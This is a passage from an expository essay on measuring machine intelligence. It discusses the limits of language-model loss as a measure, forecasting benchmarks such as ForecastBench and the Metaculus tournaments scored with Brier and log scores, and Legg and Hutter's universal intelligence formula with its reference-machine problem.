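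Model A cannot do the calculation and gives the right number a probability of 1/1024. Model B can usually do it and gives the right number a probability of 1/2. Like Model A, Model C cannot do it, but it has learned slightly more about how engineers write, which saves 0.1 bits on each open choice.

| Model | Easy tokens | Open choices | Load limit | Total bits | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
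| A | 60 | 2,394 | 10 | 2,464 | 2.464 |
| B, better at reasoning | 60 | 2,394 | 1 | 2,455 | 2.455 |
| C, better at style | 60 | 2,354 | 10 | 2,424 | 2.424 |

Model B's ability to reason improves its score by less than 0.4%. Model C's score improves by more than four times as much and ranks first, even though Model B is the better choice for deciding whether a lorry can cross the bridge.

Even with millions of tokens, an evaluator could measure the difference between Models A and B very precisely but could not tell from the average whether it came from better reasoning or slightly better prediction of style. A defender of the measure can reply that the two usually improve together, because larger models with more training get better at both. That is probably why Huang and colleagues found such a strong correlation. This argument is weaker when a developer changes the training in a way that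 improves only reasoning.

A prediction test could measure reasoning more directly by scoring only the tokens that require it, but someone would have to choose those tokens. If each passage ended in a number that the reader had to work out, and only that number were scored, the test would be much the same as an ordinary mathematics benchmark.

### Loss on long texts

Understanding a long document has a similarly small effect on the average. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss of four models changed as they saw more of a text. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. On general web pages, the loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, with no sign of levelling off. Shannon had thought the benefit of extra context ran out at around 100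 letters.

Part of this decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty, and the rest came from slow improvement on the other tokens. When Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model, its loss with short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. They describe this late improvement as small but significant. Following a contract or a proof requires connecting a sentence with something several pages earlier, and a test made up of short passages can't measure this ability. Huang and colleagues used no more than 1,900 tokens of context, so their correlation doesn't cover it.

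Three of the four models had almost identical losses once they had more than 1,000 characters of context. One of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, has 8.2 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The other two have little more than a billion parameters each and were trained on 9 trillion tokens or fewer. Scheibner and colleagues did not test the models' abilities, but Qwen3 8B is very probably better at mathematics and coding than models of that size. The three models therefore seem to differ in ability despite their similar losses, although confirming this would require benchmark scores from the same versions of the models.

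### Models trained to be assistants

The best-known AI systems are trained to do more than predict web text. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to highly rewarded answers, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

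Both kinds of training can make a model more useful while making its text predictions worse. Suppose a web page of quiz questions includes "What is the capital of Australia?" and the next line is another question. A model trained only on text might give that next line a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits. An assistant gives more probability to an answer, so it might give the same line a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 6 bits. The assistant predicts this page less well, but it is more useful to someone who asks the question because it answers "Canberra".

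Huang and colleagues left tuned models out of their study because they "are no longer general-purpose compressors". They cite some early evidence, from only one family of models, that the original model's loss still predicts the mathematical ability of its tuned version. Even if this holds more widely, two developers could tune the same model into assistants of very different ability, and the original model's loss would be the same for both.

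Tuning may also affect a model's confidence. Scheibner and colleagues compared each model's actual loss with the loss it would have if its own probabilities were exactly right. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for three of the models. For Qwen3 8B, the actual loss was consistently higher, which means the model was overconfident on that text. The reason might be that Qwen3 8B had received extra training based on a larger model's outputs, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

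The usual test also doesn't let a model reason before it predicts. The model has to assign a probability to the bridge's load limit immediately, even if it could find the number by writing out the calculation first. And because the test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, the model never has to deal with its own mistakes. The test would have replaced the mistake about deliveries that ruined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vending business with the correct text before the next prediction. Scoring a whole agent in bits, as Qin and Zhang do, addresses part of this problem, but their experiments are too small to rank today's assistants.

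### Leaked text and unequal tokens

Even a small leak of the test text into the training data can lower a model's loss more than better reasoning does. If a model has memorized 2% of the text perfectly, and that part is as hard to predict as the rest, its average loss falls by 2%. That is more than five times the reduction Model B achieved by being able to calculate the load limit.

Evaluators have some ways to check whether a model was trained on the test material. Shlegeris and colleagues found that GPT-Neo-1.3B was 54.5% accurate on passages from its training collection and 54.7% accurate on passages held back from training, so memorization was not the reason it beat people. Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each benchmark question to which a model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities were high, the model had probably been trained on the question.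 On this evidence, they excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from their mathematics results. Those models had scored higher on the mathematics benchmarks than their text loss predicted, so their loss was probably a better guide to ability than their benchmark scores.

The best way to avoid testing models on text they were trained on is to use text newer than the models, such as the news articles that Greene used. This is imperfect because new articles quote old ones, and a growing share of new web pages contains text written by language models, which may be unusually easy for other models to predict. New text also stops offering this protection once developers train on it. To compare this year's models with last year's, an evaluator has to run all of them on the same new text, because one month's news may be harder to predict than another's.

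Loss per token is not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 12,000-character passage into 3,000 tokens with an average loss of 3 bits per token, its total loss is 9,000 bits. If another splits the same passage into 2,500 tokens with an average loss of 3.5 bits, its total is 8,750 bits. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicts the passage better, with a loss of 0.73 bits per character against 0.75.

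*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), which examines Huang and colleagues' claim for code in several programming languages, makes the correction by multiplying the loss per token by the number of tokens per character. That ratio has to come from the test text itself. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss equivalent to 3.69 bits per token and, assuming roughly 3 to 4 characters per token, describes it as consistent with Shannon's one bit per character. That range gives between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character, so such an approximate ratio cannot show whether a model is above or below Shannon's estimate. The four models that Scheibner and colleagues tested averaged between 3.59 and 4.79 characters per token, depending on the model and the kind of text.

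Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text allows comparison between models that split text differently, because the number of bytes is the same for every model. Bits per byte are still not comparable across languages. A Greek letter usually takes two bytes and an English letter one, so a model that predicts letters equally well in both languages would have about half as many bits per byte in Greek.

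## Forecasts of real events

Forecasts of real events spare evaluators the need to keep finding text that models have not seen. If a model assigns a 60% chance in February to a central bank cutting interest rates in March, it cannot have memorised the outcome, which has not happened yet. Being good at predicting punctuation doesn't help it either. People can answer the same questions in the same form, so comparing models with humans is much fairer here than in next-word prediction. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger call forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence" because it requires gathering data, reasoning about causes and weighing probabilities.

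### The Brier score

Most forecasting questions have a yes-or-no answer, and evaluators usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. If f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (f − o)². Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Unlike log loss, the Brier score never exceeds 1, so one overconfident mistake has little effect on the average over many forecasts.

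The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The score the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast f, and it is smallest when f = p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that a simpler penalty, the distance between f and o, would reward exaggeration. Under that penalty, the same person expects 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

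The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of the events themselves. A forecaster who knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening still averages a score of 0.21, while one who knows that each has a 97% chance averages about 0.03. A Brier score therefore means little unless we know roughly how uncertain the questions were.

### How many questions it takes

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that shows how much luck affects a short forecasting contest. If a perfect forecaster competes with a noisier one whose scores are about 6.5% worse, the noisier forecaster wins 24% of the time over 50 questions. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 270 questions.

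A real election shows the same thing. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), compared their forecasts with prices on the betting site Polymarket for 16 US Senate races. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), where lower scores are better, the superforecasters score 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 if the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican does. The Alaska result alone changes the superforecasters' score by 0.022, which is more than their lead of 0.015 over Polymarket if the Democrat wins.

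If two forecasters answer the same n questions and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s per question, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 1.96s/√n. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark ForecastBench, compares superforecasters with market prices on 57 questions and finds a margin of about 0.017, which implies that s is about 0.065. At that value of s, it would take roughly 41 questions to reduce the margin to 0.02, 162 to reduce it to 0.01 and 649 to reduce it to 0.005.

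Those numbers give only a 50% chance of detecting a gap of the same size, and an 80% chance requires about twice as many questions. Related questions also add less information, because ten questions about one war may all depend on the same ceasefire.

### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes new questions automatically and scores the forecasts as events happen. It has two kinds of question. Market questions come from four websites where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with regularly updated records, including share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia tables and a database of armed conflicts. One dataset question asked whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later.

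A new round starts every two weeks. In the first version, each round had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. A round now has 500, split equally between market and dataset questions. Each market question needs one forecast, but each dataset question originally needed one for each of eight resolution dates (the dates when its outcomes are known), from seven days to ten years ahead.

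For the human baselines, 500 members of the public each answered 20 questions from a set of 200 in a one-hour survey. Thirty-nine superforecasters had nine days, first working alone and then discussing the questions with one another. Each group was scored on its median forecast. In the first results, superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude was given the crowd's forecasts on market questions, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

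Later models answered different questions from earlier ones, so the benchmark now adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster that scores 0.10 on a question where the market scored 0.08 gets an adjusted score of 0.02. Another that scores 0.15 where the market scored 0.16 gets −0.01, which is better despite the worse raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together.

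The leaderboard converts the result to a Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which always forecasting 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index also rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, corrected this after a reader pointed out that on a single question the index is 100 × (1 − the distance between the forecast and the outcome). The ranking is unaffected.

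### AI against superforecasters

In October 2025, superforecasters still led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd over the previous year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected models to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

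By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among AI systems. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. It breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, so its score measures the whole system rather than any single model.

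Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the machines have kept improving. This is a good objection, although the company has a commercial interest in making it. The two sides have never answered the same questions, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", which is only partly true, since the second part of the nine days was for discussion. But they had little chance to update their forecasts, which is a large part of how they normally work.

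The comparison also sets a high bar for AI systems, because the median forecast of a group is usually more accurate than the forecasts of most of its members. A system that matches the superforecaster median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and bots answer the same questions over the same period. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, compete as a team against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Scores are based on log loss, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the bots did.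 Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results for 2024 and 2025, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest.

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
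| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost caught up. The spring comparison used 99 questions. With the same spread, reducing the margin of error to 1.25 points would take about 830 questions, and reducing it to 0.26 would take about 19,000. Nobody is likely to run a contest that long, so if the teams stay this close, the tournament will not show which is better.

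People do better in individual rankings. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring. Pros still took the top four places in summer, but bots took four of the top ten. Adding more bots to the team did not help, as all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the Pros.

Machines have done better in the Metaculus Cup, another contest open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the competing forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. The Metaculus results support "equal"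 for teams, but the best individual Pros were still ahead of the best individual bots in summer.

### Waiting for the answer

Testing models on future events protects against memorising but delays the results. The longest forecasts from ForecastBench's first human round will not resolve until July 2034, and even the one-year forecasts resolved five months after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. A new entrant gets a preliminary ranking on dataset questions after about ten days. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because earlier scores are too unstable.

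Contests with human teams take longer. Metaculus ran its spring tournament from January to April 2026, and some questions resolved in May. The comparison appeared on 2 September in *Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis* (Wilson, 2026). Metaculus's best in-house bot used GPT-5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

Governments and companies often need long-range forecasts most, but these forecasts are nearly useless for testing a current model. By the time anyone knows how good a model's ten-year forecasts were, its developer will have replaced it many times. Evaluators have therefore looked for faster substitutes.

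### Shortcuts and their costs

The simplest approach is to ask about events only days or weeks away. Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a small bot contest, MiniBench, that runs every two weeks. The drawback is that most things stay the same over a short period. If each event on a list has a 97% chance of not happening, a forecaster who knows this averages a Brier score of 0.029, and one who always puts the chance at 90% averages 0.034. The gap is only 0.005, although the second forecaster expects more than three times as many changes as occur. Short-range questions also tend to be about things that are measured often. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes questions about chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

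Backtesting avoids the wait for outcomes by asking about past events that happened after the model's training data ended. Karger and colleagues consider this unreliable because developers often only estimate the date when the data ends, and later stages of training can add newer information. A model with web access may also find an article written after the event. If a model that would otherwise average 0.10 finds or remembers the answers to 20% of the questions, its score falls to 0.08, an improvement about as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

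A model trained more recently may also have an advantage in a backtest, even if it knows none of the outcomes, because it knows the recent news better and can search more precisely. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says that Claude Opus 5 was trained closer to the dates in the company's own backtest than some rivals were, and that it could not rule out that this had helped.

An evaluator can also score a forecast by how close it is to the current market price, as ForecastBench originally did for market questions that had not yet resolved. Prices are good evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But this method penalizes a forecaster who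 knows better than the market. In the Iowa Senate race, superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. On a scale where lower is better, scoring against the price gives the superforecasters 0.008 and a forecaster who copied the market a perfect 0. The Democrat won, so scoring against the result gives the superforecasters 0.23 and the copier 0.32.

Researchers can check forecasts for logical consistency immediately, without an outcome or a market price. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a war cannot be more likely to start by 2028 than by 2030. If forecasts break such a rule, some consistent set of forecasts would score better whatever happens. For example, if a model assigns 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whether or not the event happens.

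Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a forecaster who treats every event as an independent coin toss and multiplies the probabilities correctly is perfectly consistent but knows nothing about the events. The checks are most useful for finding specific weaknesses. In ForecastBench's first round, models did badly on questions about pairs of events. GPT-4o scored 0.130 on the set that included these questions (lower is better), while multiplying superforecasters' separate forecasts together would have scored 0.076.

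A newer approach is to forecast events in a game or simulation. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses a simulated world, and Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. An evaluator can replay a game 1,000 times from the same saved position. If an event happens in 630 of the replays, the evaluator can compare the forecast with 63% instead of with a single yes or no, which removes nearly all the luck. However, someone who forecasts a game well may not be able to forecast an election.

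### Copying the price

On market questions, ForecastBench showed people the market price, and models could receive it too. GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Dominus calculated that a program would score 70.9 on the Brier Index by submitting only the price it was given, matching or beating 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Across a larger set of 527 entries, 442 did demonstrably worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after Dominus accounted for the few entries that would look good by luck in so many tests.

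A low threshold would therefore let a program pass falsely by copying a price, which takes one line of code. A threshold at the superforecasters' level of 75.6 would exclude that program, and Cassi's system, at 76.6, is above both. Dominus argues that it is fair to test the superforecasters and Cassi's system separately, because other people had singled them out beforehand. On that basis, both probably did add information beyond the price.

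Forecasters can reasonably use market prices, and one superforecaster's notes on a question read, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The problem is that the forecaster then gets credit for other people's work. Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Metaculus partly addresses this problem by hiding the human forecasts, but an agent that can search the web may find a relevant market by itself.

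### Chance, expertise and action

Chance limits how much intelligence a forecasting score can measure. No one can expect to score better than 0.25 on a fair coin. If superforecasters are already close to the best possible score on a set of questions, a vastly more intelligent system would beat them only slightly, and an evaluator would need thousands of questions to detect the difference. The institute says its benchmark still has room above the superforecasters, but nobody knows how much.

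Forecasters with a good average score can also be poor at one subject. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of the year. AI did solve one, so that forecast scores 0.90. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated underestimates suggest that a record in politics and economics is a poor guide to accuracy about AI.

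As with the other measures, whether models pass depends on which humans set the standard. Models had passed the general public by October 2025, and the best systems are about level with superforecasters. But nearly everyone who isn't a superforecaster would fail the higher standard, including most people who are excellent at their jobs. A narrow statistical program might also do well on the dataset questions, since many of them are only about whether a number in a table will rise.

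AI forecasters can also pass a forecasting test without being able to do much else, though some can evidently trade. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) includes a start-up founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. The chance of doing this through fair bets alone is at most about 1 in 57,000, so if the account is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation. But the account is the founder's own, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

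Trading requires little more than a forecast and a rule for how much to bet. Running a shop, as Luna did, also requires predicting the results of one's own possible decisions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on this kind of question than on ordinary forecasts when the institute tested them about a year earlier, using questions about how one event would change the chances of another. Alexander also reports that experts still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters in November 2026. Even a good answer to such a question may not help with a decision. For example, a bad economy may make voters more likely to elect the opposition and then continue after the election, so an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments are about events that the forecaster cannot change, so neither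 tests whether a system can act.

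## Reward across many environments

Legg and Hutter object that success takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and that an agent in the real world has to choose its actions "knowing that these may affect the future". Their objection applies to forecasting as well as to text prediction.

Legg and Hutter's alternative, universal intelligence, formalises a definition that they distilled from about 70 others: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias may do better with another guess. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has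 to learn them from the rewards.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ | the score (the Greek letter upsilon) |
| π | the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history |
| μ | an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward |
| Σ | a sum over every computable environment |
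| V(μ,π) | the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program for it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | the weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |

Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Without that limit, an agent could collect infinite reward in one environment and make the rest of the sum irrelevant.

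The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits these numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that favours simple explanations will sometimes be wrong, but it does well on average when simple environments carry more weight.

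Averaging also reduces the role of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note after a yes and pockets it after a no. A sensible player soon says yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A dim player who happens to say no then survives this game but would do badly in most others.

Specialized systems get low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learner that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation.

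### Copies, money and log loss as rewards

The other criteria fit into this framework as choices of environment and reward.

| Criterion | Environment | Reward | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | a computer network or a habitat | new working copies | any ability that does not help with copying |
| Paid work | a set of commissions | the client's acceptance | finding customers, and unpaid work |
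| Earnings | a market | profit | useful work that nobody pays for |
| Text prediction and compression | a fixed text, one symbol at a time | negative log loss | any effect of the agent on what comes next |
| Forecasting | questions about real events | 1 minus the Brier score | decisions that change the events |

Each row covers only one environment, or a small family of them, and leaves the others out of the sum. The Slammer worm was very good at copying itself but could do little else, just as Deep Blue could only play chess.

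In text prediction, the agent's action is the set of probabilities it gives to the next symbol. Negative log loss has no lower limit, so it has to be capped and rescaled to serve as the reward. If an evaluator caps the loss at 20 bits per symbol and sets the reward to 1 minus the loss divided by 20, a predictor with an average loss of 1 bit gets an average reward of 0.95, and one with an average loss of 2 bits gets 0.90.

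The formula changes some of the original criteria. Because the total reward cannot exceed 1, the first copy might earn 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. The thousandth copy would then earn almost nothing, whereas a biologist counting descendants would count it the same as the first. The formula also omits the Hutter Prize's rule that a program's size counts against it, because V depends only on what the agent does. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out the resources an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

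### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose agent A collects the full reward of 1 in an environment of complexity 3 and nothing anywhere else, while agent B does the same in an environment of complexity 10. A scores 2⁻³, or 0.125, and B scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If another reference machine has a short command for B's environment but needs a longer program for A's, so that the two lengths swap, B scores 0.125 and A about 0.001, although neither agent has changed.

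The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on compression. By a theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A translator of 1,000 bits would add about 0.0001% to tufazip's version of enwik9, which is about 843 million bits long. In the formula for Υ, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 7 bits multiplied B's score by 128 and divided A's by 128.

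Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some universal prior puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. A universal prior is any set of weights that gives every computable environment some share, however small. Such a prior could put 99.9% of the weight on an environment that gives full reward for ever if the agent's first action is to press left, and no reward at any point if it is to press right. An agent that starts by pressing left then scores above 0.999, and one that starts by pressing right scores below 0.001, however capable either is afterwards.

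Even AIXI can perform badly if its prior is poorly chosen. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximize expected reward under a given prior, so it has the highest possible Υ when the test uses that same prior. Leike and Hutter gave it a "dogmatic" prior, under which departing from a particular policy almost certainly ends all future reward. As long as the policy brings reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that departing wouldn't end the reward. If the policy gets every third bit of a sequence right, AIXI receives a third of the reward, while an agent that guesses at random receives half.

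A predictor with a bad prior sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually corrects it. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct a bad prior.

### Replies to the result

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple machines, and expected highly intelligent agents to do well on any of them. Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard.

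Another reply is to require symmetry, a property that *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes as desirable in a reference machine. Under symmetry, every environment has a twin of equal weight with the rewards reversed, so a reward of 0.9 in one is 0.1 in the other. An agent that does nothing behaves identically in both, so its average over each pair is one half. Symmetry therefore rules out a test on which doing nothing gets a nearly perfect score. It doesn't determine whether A's environment or B's deserves more weight, so the ranking of A and B can still reverse.

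People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that if everyone settles on one minimal machine, the exact choice matters little. But that argument is about learning from data, where a fixed number of extra bits does limited harm, while Leike and Hutter's result is about agents that act.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor does not justify the weights. The environments that matter to people, such as a hospital or a family, are not the ones with the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter propose measuring complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia, as a partial remedy. An environment full of human customs would then need a much shorter description.

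Leike and Hutter's proof is a serious problem for universal intelligence as an objective definition. Legg and Hutter gave their measure a "yes" for being unbiased, when "debatable" would have been fairer. The proof is less of a problem when the formula is used as a guide for building tests, since anyone who tests general ability has to choose the tasks and their weights. The Remote Labor Index required a similar choice about which freelance projects to include.

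### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case, the sum has infinitely many terms, and some of the programs never produce a next observation. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates Υ by sampling. Its test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates random programs and uses each one as an environment. Each additional bit halves the chance of generating a program, so shorter programs appear more often and the test doesn't need to weight them separately.

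The reference machine was BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, plus an added command for producing randomness. Any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one turn was discarded. A random bit determined whether a program's rewards were reversed in sign, so an agent that acted at random averaged zero reward.

In most tests, each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were the random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and did comparatively worse in shorter trials, so even on one reference machine the ranking depends on how long the agents have to learn.

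The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of observation and reward. This is slightly reassuring about the choice of reference machine, but all the variants were similar to BF. Legg and Veness describe their results as a single data point in support of the approach.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's universal intelligence, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. In the AIQ sample, more than 60% of the programs had over 10 symbols, which suggests that long programs can still matter as a group because there are so many of them, even though each has a tiny weight. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments once programs reached 30 symbols.

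Legg and Hutter concede that a human's universal intelligence might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness describe a related test in which people did no better than simple Q-learning, and they suspect that its random patterns suited algorithms better than people. If such a test set the threshold for human-level AI, a program that learns from a small table and does nothing else of interest could pass.

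### A language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) deals with the strangeness of random programs by using a small language model as the reference machine. The test, a new version of the 1998 C-test, consists of sequences to continue. One begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. These are the first letters of the chemical symbols in order, so the next is M, for magnesium. A BF program for this sequence would have to contain the list of elements. A language model has already learned the list, so a few words of description are enough.

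The difficulty of an item is the log loss of the shortest hint that leads the small model to the answer, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses to reach it. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised this measure, which is computable in principle because it counts running time as well as length. In practice, Hernández-Orallo uses another language model to search for short hints, so the result is an upper estimate.

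With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, 51 of 151 generated items passed all the checks. Twelve language models then tried to give the next five terms of each sequence. Their success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, had a fitted success rate of two-thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits and one-third at 190 bits. The hardest item was 380 bits, so the test has some room to measure models stronger than all twelve, and far stronger than Qwen3-14B, which set the scale.

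Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other reference machines, which gives some evidence of how much the choice of machine matters in practice. The table shows the difficulty, in bits, at which each model's fitted success rate falls to two-thirds.

| Model tested | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
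| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 | 59 | 71 |

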